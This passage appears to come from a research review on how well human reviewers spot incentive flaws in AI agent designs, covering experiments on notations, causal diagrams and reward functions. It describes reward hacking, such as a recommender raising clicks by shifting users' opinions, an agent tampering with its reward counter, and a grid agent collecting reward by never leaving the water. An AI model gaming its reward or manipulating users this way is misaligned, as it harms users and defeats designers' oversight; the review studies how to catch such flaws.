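| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | Nothing else | Clicks |
| Posts | Influenced opinions | Clicks |

The flaw is almost explicit in the second row. But such tables can grow very quickly. A diagram with ten places in a row where the path splits in two and rejoins has only 40 arrows but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes. A shorter table could list each variable that lies on at least one route.

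### Counting threats instead of right answers

In some experiments, participants had to find problems, which is closer to a reviewer's job. Several of these experiments compared attack trees with misuse cases. An *attack tree* starts from an attacker's goal and branches into ways of achieving it, then into ways of achieving each of those. A *misuse case* adds hostile users and their actions to an ordinary description of what a system does.

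In *Experimental comparison of attack trees and misuse cases for security threat identification*, Opdahl and Sindre (2009) found that attack trees allowed better analysis than misuse cases, according to a summary in *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025). *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a later experiment with practitioners in their own workplace. Attack trees tended to help them identify more threats, as in two experiments with students, but misuse cases led them to more threats from the earlier stages of development.

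Finding more threats doesn't necessarily mean a higher detection rate, because some of the threats may be unrealistic and the list may still omit the most important one. The participants were also using a technique to explore a system, whereas a reviewer often gets a finished document.

Even so, reviewers of agent designs could borrow the question an attack tree starts with, which is how an attacker could reach a given goal. A reviewer could treat the agent as the attacker and put "get more clicks without serving users better" at the top of the tree. The branches might include making users angry, getting them hooked and tampering with the click counter. This makes the reviewer look for ways the design could fail, which people in the capture-the-flag experiment may have stopped doing once they found a winning plan. If attack trees work mainly by prompting this question, a nested list might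 work as well as a drawing. The comparison with misuse cases can't settle that, because the techniques differ in both the question and the format.

Tor Stålhane and Guttorm Sindre compared text with diagrams for identifying hazards in a series of experiments that Labunets and colleagues summarise. Written misuse cases helped people find more threats involving a system's functions or its users' behaviour, while sequence diagrams were better for threats involving its internal workings. Stålhane and Sindre concluded that information about how a system works "must also be continuously kept in the analyst's focus". In these experiments, the better notation depended on the task, as cognitive fit predicts, whereas tables beat diagrams throughout the comprehension experiments.

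Incentive flaws can involve how users react to posts, as with the recommender, or an agent's internal workings, as when an agent edits its own reward function. A review that used only one notation might therefore catch one kind better than the other.

Labunets and colleagues also describe an experiment by Hoisl and colleagues (2014) that included finding errors in the models under test. Participants worked with test scenarios in semi-structured English, diagrams or a fully structured text language. Those who used semi-structured English were faster and more accurate, and liked their notation better. Hoisl and colleagues suggested that the diagrams became hard to follow in complex scenarios and that the fully structured language needed more preparation.

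### Goal models and safety arguments

Diagrams in the language i* show the goals of people, organisations and software, and how they depend on one another. They can also show that achieving one goal helps or hurts another. This could be useful for agent designs, because a causal influence diagram shows what the agent is rewarded for but not what its users want. In an i* diagram, a reviewer might see that getting more clicks hurts a user's goal of being well informed.

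The experiments on goal models give little reason to expect readers to understand a diagram alone better than text. Sharafi and colleagues (2013) compared diagrams in Tropos, a method based on i*, with structured text. Labunets and colleagues report that participants were equally accurate with both but took considerably longer with the diagrams. Participants were fastest with a version that combined the two, but they used it last, after they had learned the notation.

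Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi also cite an experiment in which 28 graduate students read security models in three notations. Comprehension was best with BPMN, a flowchart-like notation for business processes, and about equal for misuse cases and Secure Tropos, an extension of Tropos for security. The students only had to identify single items, such as the security criterion, so the experiment did not test whether they could trace a conflict between two goals, which is the main reason to draw such a model.

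Safety cases are also often drawn as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common choice, a claim such as "the training process does not reward deception" branches into smaller claims and finally into evidence. Risk diagrams have similar branches, so Labunets and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewer might miss fewer unsupported claims with a table that lists each claim beside its evidence. A table may be less helpful for judging whether the smaller claims together establish the larger one, because the reviewer then has to notice that an argument is missing. None of the comprehension scores above measure that skill.

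### Preference and performance

Readers are poor judges of which notation works best for them. All 12 students in Zimmerman and colleagues' study found hierarchies easier to read, although half of them had just misread one without knowing it. Participants in Sharafi and colleagues' study preferred the diagrams that slowed them down. In earlier studies by Labunets, Massacci and others, people applied whole risk-assessment methods over a longer period. They rated the visual methods as more effective but got about equally good results with both types.

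Confidence was no better a guide to accuracy in Czepa and colleagues' experiment. Master's students agreed that their answers were correct at similar rates for temporal logic (46%) and the event processing language (44%), but their average scores for meaning were 31% with temporal logic and 50% with the event processing language.

*Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (2024) seems to give the opposite result. It tested 25 students, researchers and professors, most of whom had never been taught attack-defense trees, which add countermeasures to attack trees. People who made fewer mistakes generally found the notation easier, and those who applied it better found it more useful. But the study compared only people using the same notation. People who are good at something tend to find it easy, and this can be true of every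 notation even if the most popular one leads to the most mistakes.

Preferences still affect whether anyone uses a notation. Labunets found in her doctoral thesis that visual models can make a method seem easier to use, but also less useful if the models become too large to understand. A laboratory would need a test with seeded flaws to find out which format helps its reviewers, because asking them would only show which one they are willing to read.

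### Task, familiarity, size and layout

Tables were best for listing linked facts about risks, diagrams for finding threats inside a system, and text for finding threats that involved users. Adding a second format can help if it contains information the reader needs. Labunets and colleagues cite five experiments by Abrahão and colleagues (2013), with 112 participants, in which sequence diagrams improved comprehension of written requirements. They also cite experiments in which design diagrams did not help people understand code, apparently because the diagrams left out how the program worked. A causal influence diagram may therefore be a useful addition to a design document, though not for spotting a wrong reward weight.

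Familiarity with a notation often helps too. In one experiment that Labunets and colleagues describe, all participants understood written use cases well, but only those who already knew BPMN understood its diagrams well. Zimmerman and colleagues expected aeronautics students to benefit from knowing about aircraft. The students were about as accurate as the computer scientists but took almost four hours rather than about three, so knowing the notation seems to have saved more time than knowing the subject.

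*An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for cybersecurity requirements* tested a diagram that puts an unwanted event in the middle, with its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Graduate students new to security modelling performed much like security experts when the scope was clear and they knew the kind of system. This result may not carry over to agent designs, which often involve unfamiliar systems and open-ended behaviour.

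It is hard to tell whether a notation helps readers because it is good or because they already know it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (Hickey, 2026) describes a planned experiment that tries to separate the two. Software engineers who know neither of two formal languages will read the same five specifications in each language, and in neutral mathematical notation as a baseline. One specification will contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory instead of reading. A similar clause in an agent design would show whether reviewers notice a planted flaw.

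Most of these experiments used documents of a few pages, but real documents can be far longer. Dulac and colleagues worked with a specification of more than 500 pages for part of an aircraft's flight management system. Even its writers needed help navigating it. Dulac and colleagues recommend generating several views of the same model, each leaving out whatever is irrelevant to a particular question. One of their views was a decision tree that replaced five pages of text and six AND/OR tables. In their experience, it made omissions easier to spot, but they did not test this on other readers.

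Another of their views showed only the transitions that a system could not make. When almost every state connects to almost every other, the missing connections are easier to check. A similar view could help with causal influence diagrams, where a missing arrow can hide a flaw. With 12 variables in a fixed causal order, there are 66 possible arrows. If the designer draws 15, leaving out the other 51 also makes claims about the system, mostly that one variable has no direct effect on another. An ordinary diagram shows these claims only as blank space, but a list would let the reviewer question them one by one, starting with those that separate something the agent can influence from something that affects its reward.

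## Experiments on reading causal diagrams

A causal influence diagram is useful only if people can draw correct conclusions from a graph of causes and effects. Nobody appears to have tested reviewers on these diagrams, but psychologists and economists have tested how well people use ordinary causal graphs, which don't mark decisions or rewards.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments on everyday choices. In the first, 1,718 people advised Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. She could take a half-hour walk every weekend, keep to a healthy diet, avoid her friends or watch less TV. One group saw only the question, a second also read a short text about what affects weight, and a third saw the same causes as a diagram. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct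 because it was the most direct cause.

In the second experiment, participants answered a question about how Bob, who has type 2 diabetes, could control it. The third experiment repeated both questions with new participants. The diabetes figures below are for people who didn't have the disease.

| Correct answers | Question only | With text | With diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight, first experiment | 89% | 83% | 80% |
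| Weight, repeat | 89% | 81% | 77% |
| Diabetes, second experiment | 70% | – | 87% |
| Diabetes, repeat | 67% | – | 87% |

The diagram made people worse at the familiar problem, about weight, and better at the unfamiliar one, about diabetes. Their confidence shifted the same way, with the share who felt very confident falling from 83% to 70% on weight and rising from 42% to 69% on diabetes. People who had type 2 diabetes also did worse with the diagram in the second experiment, but there were only 23 of them and the drop was not significant.

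In the fourth experiment, causal information lowered accuracy on a question about retirement savings from 70% to 58%. The same participants answered questions about imaginary factories, robots and aliens. With diagrams, they got 81% of these right, compared with 65% of the real-world questions, so they could evidently read the diagrams. But nobody answered the imaginary questions without causal information, since they could only have guessed. These results therefore don't show how much a diagram helps.

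The evidence that diagrams help people in unfamiliar domains therefore comes mainly from Bob's question, and it is not very stable. On a different question about diabetes in the fourth experiment, the gain for people without diabetes was small and not significant.

### How much detail to show

Jane's diagram included causes that had little to do with the best answer. One was an indirect cause involving her friends, and the share of people who told her to avoid them rose from 1% to 4%. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested whether such extra detail was the problem by comparing full diagrams with versions that showed only the paths leading to the best answer. Other versions added two variables to the short diagram or highlighted the relevant paths of the full one in orange. The first row below covers questions about weight, and the others cover 12 topics such as buying a house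 or giving to charity.

| No diagram | Relevant paths only | Relevant paths plus two variables | Full diagram, highlighted | Full diagram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 68% | 84% | – | – | 68% |
| 59% | 73% | – | – | 60% |
| 66% | – | – | 81% | 65% |
| 54% | 75% | 63% | – | 59% |

The full diagram was no better than having no diagram, while the short and highlighted versions usually helped. The highlighted version contained the same information as the full one, so Kleinberg and Marsh conclude that people mainly struggle to tell which part of a diagram matters.

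These versions also revealed much of the answer, because the experimenters knew the best choice and pointed to it. Nobody can point reviewers to a flaw that hasn't been found, but software could highlight every path from an agent's decision to its reward that passes through something the designers want left alone, such as users' opinions. The designers would have to list these protected variables, which is easier than listing flaws. However, the highlighting might distract reviewers from looking for missing arrows.

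It is uncertain how much extra detail reduces accuracy. In the last row of the table, two additional variables cut accuracy by 11 points. Korshakova, Marsh and Kleinberg, in *Quantifying the Utility of Causal Models for Decision-Making*, found a gentler decline among 598 people, from 76% with two variables to 70% with eleven. In a second experiment, people made better choices with diagrams that had a feedback loop than with diagrams that didn't (74% against 69%). Causal influence diagrams can't contain loops, so if a company retrains its click model every month, the designer has to draw separate nodes for each month, which makes the diagram larger.

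### Prior beliefs

Extra detail is probably not the whole explanation. In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) asked 337 people to explain their choices on four questions about health and money. Accuracy was 62% without causal information, 54% with text and 50% with a diagram. In all three conditions, people relied on things the question hadn't mentioned, such as side effects, personal preferences and how easy an option would be. One participant thought that spreading savings over many assets would increase risk because the investments would be harder to track.

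Among participants who saw a diagram, those who said they relied on it because they knew little about the topic answered correctly more often. Prior knowledge and experience correlated with correct answers among participants given no causal information, but not among those given a diagram. These correlations come from an exploratory study, and the researchers did not check whether participants' beliefs were true.

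In an earlier experiment, *Tell me something I don't know*, Kleinberg and Marsh tried to make people more aware of the gaps in their knowledge. They asked some participants to explain how diabetes develops and how treatment works, and others only to list facts about diabetes, before answering five questions about it. Among people without diabetes, those who listed facts got 75% of answers right without a diagram and 60% with one, while those who wrote explanations got 71% right either way. Among people with diabetes, neither the task nor the diagram had a significant effect.

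A diagram lowered the accuracy of people without experience by 15 points, which is another reason to doubt that diagrams reliably help them. The explanation task removed that loss, but it may help a safety reviewer less, because a reviewer's experience with the system is more like the experience participants with diabetes had with the disease.

### Rejecting models that conflict with data

*Choice with Competing Models* (Ambuehl and Thysen, 2025) reports much better performance on a different task. Its 414 subjects, at a university laboratory in Zurich, chose how much to invest by following one of two advisers. Each adviser had a causal model, shown as a graph and described in words, that linked the investment, the subject's bonus and two coloured counters. Subjects could check the models against 18 charts of correlations, 12 of which held a third variable fixed.

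Suppose one adviser's model is:

investment → red counter → bonus

If the investment affects the bonus only through the red counter, investment and bonus should be uncorrelated whenever the counter stays the same. If a chart shows a correlation even then, the model is wrong. Subjects had to work this out themselves, because the instructions didn't explain how the models related to the charts.

In the 14 rounds where one model was right and the other wrong, subjects chose the right one 10 times on average, versus 7 expected from guessing. Ambuehl and Thysen estimate that about three fifths of them consistently rejected wrong models, apart from random slips that led to a wrong choice in about one round in ten. Another fifth or so noticed conflicts with simple correlations, but missed those that appeared only when a third variable stayed fixed. The rest made no consistent use of the data. Tripling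 the payments didn't improve results, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain the failures.

Few subjects were experts, and only 54% could complete the saying "correlation does not…". Even so, the median subject opened just four charts per round, which suggests that subjects worked out what each model predicted and then looked for the charts that could show which model was right.

Several differences between the tasks could explain why these subjects did better than people advising Jane:

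- They had no prior beliefs about coloured counters.
- They had data that could prove a model wrong, while Zheng and colleagues' participants had to take the diagram on trust.
- They compared two models, so they could concentrate on the points where the models disagreed.
- They didn't have to translate a general cause such as "healthy diet" into a specific action.

The two sets of experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

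A reviewer of an agent design may lack some of these advantages. Before training there may be no data on how the agent affects its users, and even good data can fit two diagrams with different incentives. The reviewer also usually sees only one diagram. Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects always had to follow one of two advisers, even in four extra rounds where both were wrong, and in those rounds they tended to pick the model with fewer conflicts. The experiment therefore measured how well people choose the better of two models, not how often they detect a flaw in a single one.

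### Mistakes about independence

Some incentive tests require the reviewer to judge whether one variable gives any information about another. Psychologists have found two common mistakes in such judgements.

The first is a violation of the *Markov condition*, under which only a variable's effects give further information about it once its direct causes are known. Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings, and nothing else links the two. Once the interest rate is known, the trade deficit is no further evidence about savings. But people who know the interest rate still tend to think high savings more likely when the deficit is small.

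*A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025) reports that more than a dozen studies have found this mistake. In Rehder's experiment with 112 students, the irrelevant fact shifted estimates by an average of 9.6 points on a 100-point scale. When one of the four causal links prevented its effect instead of promoting it, the shift was only 2.5 points and no longer significant. Rehder proposes that people start by imagining cases in which everything is present or everything is absent, and consider few others. Neither case fits all the arrows when one link is preventive.

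Rehder described the links in words, but drawing them doesn't seem to prevent the mistake. In *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024) showed students a graph of three variables, and the students still made it. The mistake was about as large with a limit of 20 seconds per question as with 6 seconds. People might still do better with several minutes.

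The second mistake involves two causes of the same effect. Suppose a user complains if they dislike a post, are having a bad day, or both. Each cause is present half the time, independently of the other. A recommender that sees a complaint should put the chance that the user disliked the post at 2/3. If it could also learn from the user's private messages what kind of day they were having, that chance would fall to 1/2 for a bad day and rise to 1 for a fine one. Reading the messages could therefore help it choose posts, even though a bad day has no effect on whether the user likes a post.

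People often miss this kind of connection. In a similar problem from Kolvoort and colleagues, when participants learned that one cause was absent, they should have raised their estimate of the other by 29 points, but they raised it by less than one. When they learned that the cause was present, they should have lowered their estimate of the other by 11 points, but they raised it by 5. Only 26 people remained in this analysis after the researchers excluded those with large overall errors, though other studies have also found the mistake.

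In a review, the first mistake would tend to cause false alarms, because the reviewer would think that a redundant observation was useful to the agent. The second would cause reviewers to miss flaws. For example, a reviewer might conclude that the recommender had no use for private messages and see no harm in giving it access to them. Neither mistake should affect the test for instrumental control incentives, which is probably the safest of the four incentive tests to do by eye because it only requires following arrows forwards from the decision to the reward.

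Reviewers may also feel confident when they make these mistakes. In a second experiment, Kolvoort and colleagues found that neither mistake was associated with low confidence.

All these participants estimated probabilities. A reviewer can instead trace paths with the d-separation rule, which gives the right answer if applied correctly. However, *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls the reason the rule works "often unintuitive", so reviewers may find it hard to notice when they have misapplied it.

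Researchers face the same problem when they use causal graphs to find *confounders*, common causes that can make one variable seem to affect another. The tutorial *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) explains that in practice researchers use software to find which paths are open and which variables to adjust for, since the answers follow mechanically from the graph. It also warns that whether the graph is correct is almost always debatable. Work on reading independence from graphs seems to consist mostly of tutorials, theory and applications, and a tutorial can't show whether researchers find more confounders with a graph than without one.

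### A reviewer who knows the system

A safety reviewer has to work out what a diagram implies and judge whether it is accurate. Prior beliefs can interfere with the first task but are essential for the second. A reviewer who trusts the product team might dismiss a path from posts through users' opinions to clicks, even though the diagram shows it. But the same reviewer may be the only person who knows that the company retrains its click model every month, and that the diagram is therefore missing an arrow.

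This suggests doing the two tasks separately. Reviewers could replace variable names with letters while working out the incentives, so that reassuring labels can't influence the result. The evidence that this helps is weak. In one of their experiments on detail, Kleinberg and Marsh relabelled the weight diagrams to describe an alien dance contest and kept the same arrows. Accuracy was no higher, at 81% with the short diagrams and 63% with the full one, compared with 84% and 68% for weight. The comparison is imperfect because people could answer many of the weight questions from general knowledge. Still, having software trace the paths looks better than hiding the labels.

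The reviewer could then concentrate on whether any arrows are wrong or missing. People often make mistakes when drawing even very simple cases. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, 136 people drew the causes in a story with the structure A → B → outcome. About half drew that chain, and another 24% added a direct arrow from A to the outcome. The remaining 28% drew something else, often with the outcome before B.

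Having two people draw the diagram separately from the same design document could catch such errors. Any arrow that appears in only one version would give the reviewer a specific disagreement to investigate, much as the rival advisers did for Ambuehl and Thysen's subjects. This wouldn't help with anything the document omits, such as the monthly retraining.

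## Experiments on reward functions and the flaws experts miss

A causal diagram doesn't show how much reward an agent gets for each outcome, so a reviewer looking for quantitative flaws has to read the reward function. Trained practitioners often get even very short reward functions wrong, although most of the evidence comes from people writing them, not reviewing them.

### Four numbers for a small grid

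In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, to design a reward for an agent in a small grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. The agent is hungry at every step unless it has just eaten. It can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The goal is for the agent to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry.

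A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each condition the agent can be in: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. The simplest correct answer is [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives a reward of 1 for every step without hunger. Participants had an hour, could train agents and see how well they performed, and could win a $10 bonus if their agent was among the ten best.

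The researchers then computed the best policy under each submitted function and checked whether it kept hunger away as well as the best policy under [0, 0, 1, 1]. The food and water could be in any two corners, so a correct function had to work for every layout.

| Grid | Participants | Valid in the easiest layout | Valid in the hardest layout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 × 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
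| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

In the smaller grid, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. In the larger grid, it is five steps away in the easiest and 16 in the hardest.

Participants could have avoided these failures by submitting [0, 0, 1, 1], since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants added rewards or penalties to guide the agent, a practice called *reward shaping*.

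Participants' comments as they worked suggest why so many went wrong. Most (83%) ranked the four conditions from best to worst and assigned rewards to match. Only 30% mentioned how the rewards would add up over time. An agent maximises total reward, so the time it can spend in a condition matters as much as the reward for that condition.

### An agent that never leaves the water

One participant, P25, ranked the agent's four possible states and assigned rewards to match: 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, -0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and -1.0 for being both. The agent can collect the 0.3 for most of the episode by standing at the water and drinking, even though the values look reasonable as a ranking of single moments.

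If the agent stays at the water, it gets thirsty again after about ten steps and stays thirsty for one step, until it drinks. It therefore earns 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 every 11 steps, or about 0.18 a step.

Now suppose the agent commutes to food that is d steps away. It walks there (0.3 a step), eats ten times (1 each), walks back thirsty (−1 a step) and drinks once (0.3). Its average reward per step is

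(0.3d + 10 − d + 0.3) / (2d + 11).

| Distance to food | Staying at the water | Commuting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.18 | 8.2 / 17 = 0.48 |
| 9 steps | 0.18 | 4.0 / 29 = 0.14 |

Booth and colleagues report that drinking forever is the best policy under this function, but the rough calculation suggests that this depends on the layout. It suggests the agent does better by drinking forever and never eating if the food is far away, but by commuting, as the designer wanted, if the food is nearby.

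The calculation assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the way to the food and always eats exactly ten times. It gives the last meal the full reward of 1, even though thirst has returned by then, and ignores discounting and the 200-step limit. These simplifications mostly overstate the reward from commuting. If the agent can get thirsty on the way and turns back when it does, and the last meal earns −0.35, commuting earns about 0.32 per step at a distance of three and −0.08 at nine. The conclusions are the same, but staying at the water is now better from a distance of five steps instead of eight.

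The simplifications change the result for another participant, P23, whose function was [-0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. Booth and colleagues found this function valid in the easiest layout but not in the hardest. At nine steps, the function looks sound under the simple calculation, which gives 0.50 for commuting and 0.45 for staying. Allowing for thirst on the way lowers the commuting figure to about 0.39, below the figure for staying. P23 had described this type of flaw, saying that an agent might "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food", but evidently still did not avoid it.

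As with the rock penalty in the diamond grid, a reviewer can't find the flaw from the reward function alone. Here, they also need to know the distance to the food, the rate at which thirst returns and the rules about eating.

A causal influence diagram would not help much either. If the diagram shows the agent's whole situation as one node, it is identical for P25's function and for [0, 0, 1, 1], because in both cases the action affects the situation and the situation affects the reward. If hunger and thirst have separate nodes, P25's diagram has an extra arrow from thirst to the reward. But that arrow isn't a reliable warning, because it also appears in the diagram for [-0.05, -0.01, 1.0, 0.5], which did best in earlier research on a version of this task. The test for instrumental control incentives is positive for thirst under both P25's function and the correct one, since a thirsty agent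 can't eat.

### What a training run can tell a reviewer

Participants could test their ideas by training agents, and 93% tried at least two reward functions. Such trial and error is normal practice. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92% of 24 practitioners had used it to design their most recent reward function.

A reward function designed by trial and error can suit one learning method and not another. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how much of the time the agents avoided hunger. They then changed a setting of the learning algorithm, such as its discount factor, and ranked the functions again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical. One participant's function produced an average of 232,055 hunger-free steps over all of training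 with one algorithm, but only 107 with another. Repeat runs also showed a gap, but a smaller one.

These experiments measured how well agents did during limited training, so one poor run doesn't prove that the reward function is flawed, because the agent may just have learned slowly. One good run is also weak evidence that the function is sound, especially if the designers will later use a different algorithm or train for longer.

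### Choosing between two reward functions

Reviewing a reward function may be easier than writing one, because reviewers don't have to invent anything and can reject a design if they find a single policy that scores well but behaves badly. It may also be harder if they know less about the task than the designer does.

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) came closer to this situation in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. They gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for the hunger-and-thirst grid and asked which function in each pair better matched a domain expert's preferences. Participants could watch 12 recorded runs that the expert had ranked. In some rounds they also saw the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, which measures how closely a reward function agrees with such a ranking.

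To calculate the score, take every pair of runs that the expert compared and check whether the reward function puts them in the same order. Let P be the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the score is

(P − Q) / (P + Q),

so 1 means full agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. With ties, the denominator becomes √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where X counts the pairs tied only under the reward function and Y those tied only in the expert's ranking.

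Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that earns 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The two orders are:

- **Reward function:** success, risky trip, parked, crash
- **Person:** success, parked, risky trip, crash

The two orders match on five of the six pairs and differ only on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

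A reward function can get a perfect score and still be flawed, because the score covers only the outcomes that somebody ranked. If the designer changes the crash penalty to −91, the risky trip is worth −0.1, all six pairs agree and the score rises to 1. But a trip with a 9% chance of a crash is still worth 0.91, so the car would do better by taking it than by staying parked.

Each participant worked under three conditions:

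| Information shown | Correct choices | Average time | Workload rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward functions only | 65% | 661 seconds | 3.2 |
| Functions and score | 93% | 334 seconds | 2.0 |
| Functions, score and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 393 seconds | 1.8 |

A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better than agents trained on the other one. The paper's summary reports an improvement of 41%, which is a relative gain. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 28 points with the score alone and 30 with the score and the plot. The differences in time were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

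Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Yet in all 12 pairs listed in the paper's appendix, the better function gives less reward for being hungry and not thirsty. In 11 of the 12, the worse function gives a positive reward for that condition, as P25's did, and agents trained on it typically spent only one or two steps of an episode without hunger. A reviewer who had asked whether the agent could collect reward by waiting at the water would therefore have got at least 11 pairs right. Nobody has tested whether prompting people with that question works as well as showing them the score.

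The experiment probably overstates how much the score would help in practice. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no mistakes. Participants could usually get the right answer by picking the function with the higher score. They also didn't have to spend time producing the ranking.

Participants always compared two functions, so these percentages don't measure how often they would detect a flaw in a single function. A standard model of perception gives a rough conversion, assuming that each function gives readers a noisy impression of its quality and that they miss flawed functions and flag sound ones at the same rate. In this model, 65% accuracy on pairs corresponds to flagging about 61% of flawed functions and 39% of sound ones. With the score, the figures would be about 85% and 15%. These estimates apply only to functions that differ as much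 as the pairs tested.

How many rankings the score needs is also unclear. In the grid, scores based on 12 runs correlated well (0.83) with scores based on 1,200. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), which used the score to screen rewards for a racing game, found that the score predicted success reliably only once the researchers had collected enough preferences. In the main experiments, they collected just ten per round for up to four rounds, which was probably too few.

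### Tuning eight weights

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each video clip in a set of pairs, and so whether the weights favoured the clip an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the alignment score, which updated after every change to the weights.

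Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the score and 20% in the group without it. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042), and the spread of the results implies that one of the five people without the score had almost complete success and the other four had almost none. One more such success would have raised that group's rate to about 40%.

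Participants without the score could already check their weights against every clip shown, so the benefit seems to have come from having software add up the agreements and disagreements. Even with that help, people changed their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

### Reading a longer reward function

Real reward functions can have many more terms than these. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) tested how well people understood reward functions explained in different ways. The more features a function had, the less people understood it and the harder they found the work. Giving people the reward information directly worked well at every level of complexity, but showing all or nearly all of it increased their workload. In complex cases, abstractions of the reward were the best alternative and took less work to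 use.

These findings support giving reviewers the actual weights along with a shorter summary. But someone can know every weight and still not see what an agent will do with them, as with Booth and colleagues' participants, who had chosen the numbers themselves.

Showing an agent's expected future rewards broken down by type might help reviewers. For P25's function, such a display could reveal that almost all the expected reward came from standing at the water. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* describes an experiment in which 124 non-experts watched an agent play a simple strategy game. Bars showing expected rewards by type significantly improved people's understanding of the agent only when combined with maps of the agent's attention. The bars require a trained agent, so they can't help with a review before training.

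### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks that a reviewer can apply to a reward function:

| Check | What the reviewer asks |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe shaping | Does the reward pay for a way of behaving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, instead of an outcome? |
| Order of preference | When people agree that one drive is better than another, does it score higher? |
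| Risk tolerance | How likely must a crash be before staying parked scores higher than driving? |
| Loopholes | If a trained agent has a bad habit, does the habit raise its score? |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out something people care about? |
| Redundant attributes | Does the reward count the same outcome twice? |
| Trial and error | Did the designers adjust the reward until their agents performed well? |
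| Incomplete description | Do the designers leave out the discount, the time step or the conditions that end a drive? |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem, while failing one of the others is a warning. Only the check for loopholes requires a trained agent.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to published research on self-driving cars. For nine reward functions, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher score. Reviewers can expose the flaw in P25's function in a similar way, by comparing the agent's reward for staying put with its reward for acting.

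The check for risk tolerance is stricter. It finds the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

score if parked = p × score for success + (1 − p) × score for a crash.

With the earlier scores of 10, 0 and −50, p is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a trip is 10 km and crashes happen halfway, the car covers 55 km per crash. Any car that crashes less often than that would score better by driving than by staying parked. To raise the threshold to 100,000 km, the designer would need a crash penalty of about 100,000 instead of 50, which few people would guess from reading the weights.

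Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers crash in the United States. None of the nine published reward functions they examined required a car to drive more safely than those drivers. Even the strictest function would have favoured driving over staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as they do. One of the nine was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that function shouldn't be judged by real-world standards.

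A low crash penalty may be deliberate. If the penalty is high from the start, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Most of these papers appeared at leading conferences or in respected journals, so other experts had presumably reviewed them. Those reviewers may not have considered it their job to examine the reward, and they often lacked the information to do so. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described the reward, discount, time step and conditions for ending a drive. They had to ask the other nine papers' authors for details.

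The survey doesn't give a false alarm rate for the checks. The inventors applied the checks themselves, and all nine functions failed the one for risk tolerance, so it didn't separate better functions from worse ones. A failed check also doesn't prove that a trained car will drive badly. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the trained agents, perhaps because designers had adjusted their rewards until such behaviour disappeared. But Pan and colleagues' experiments showed that a faulty reward that is harmless with one agent can do harm with a stronger one.

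### Wrong beliefs about the world

In Mechergui and Sreedharan's example, the supervisor mixed up two switches and chose a bad reward because of this wrong belief about the agent's world. Booth and colleagues' participants could see the rules of the grid, so their mistakes were probably mostly failures of reasoning.

Shaheen, West and Zhang, in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, studied wrong beliefs. Their 211 participants, mostly undergraduates, helped plan routes for an elf who had to reach a cookie without falling into holes. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that the ground was stable, and told others that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and no participant saw the elf carry out a plan.

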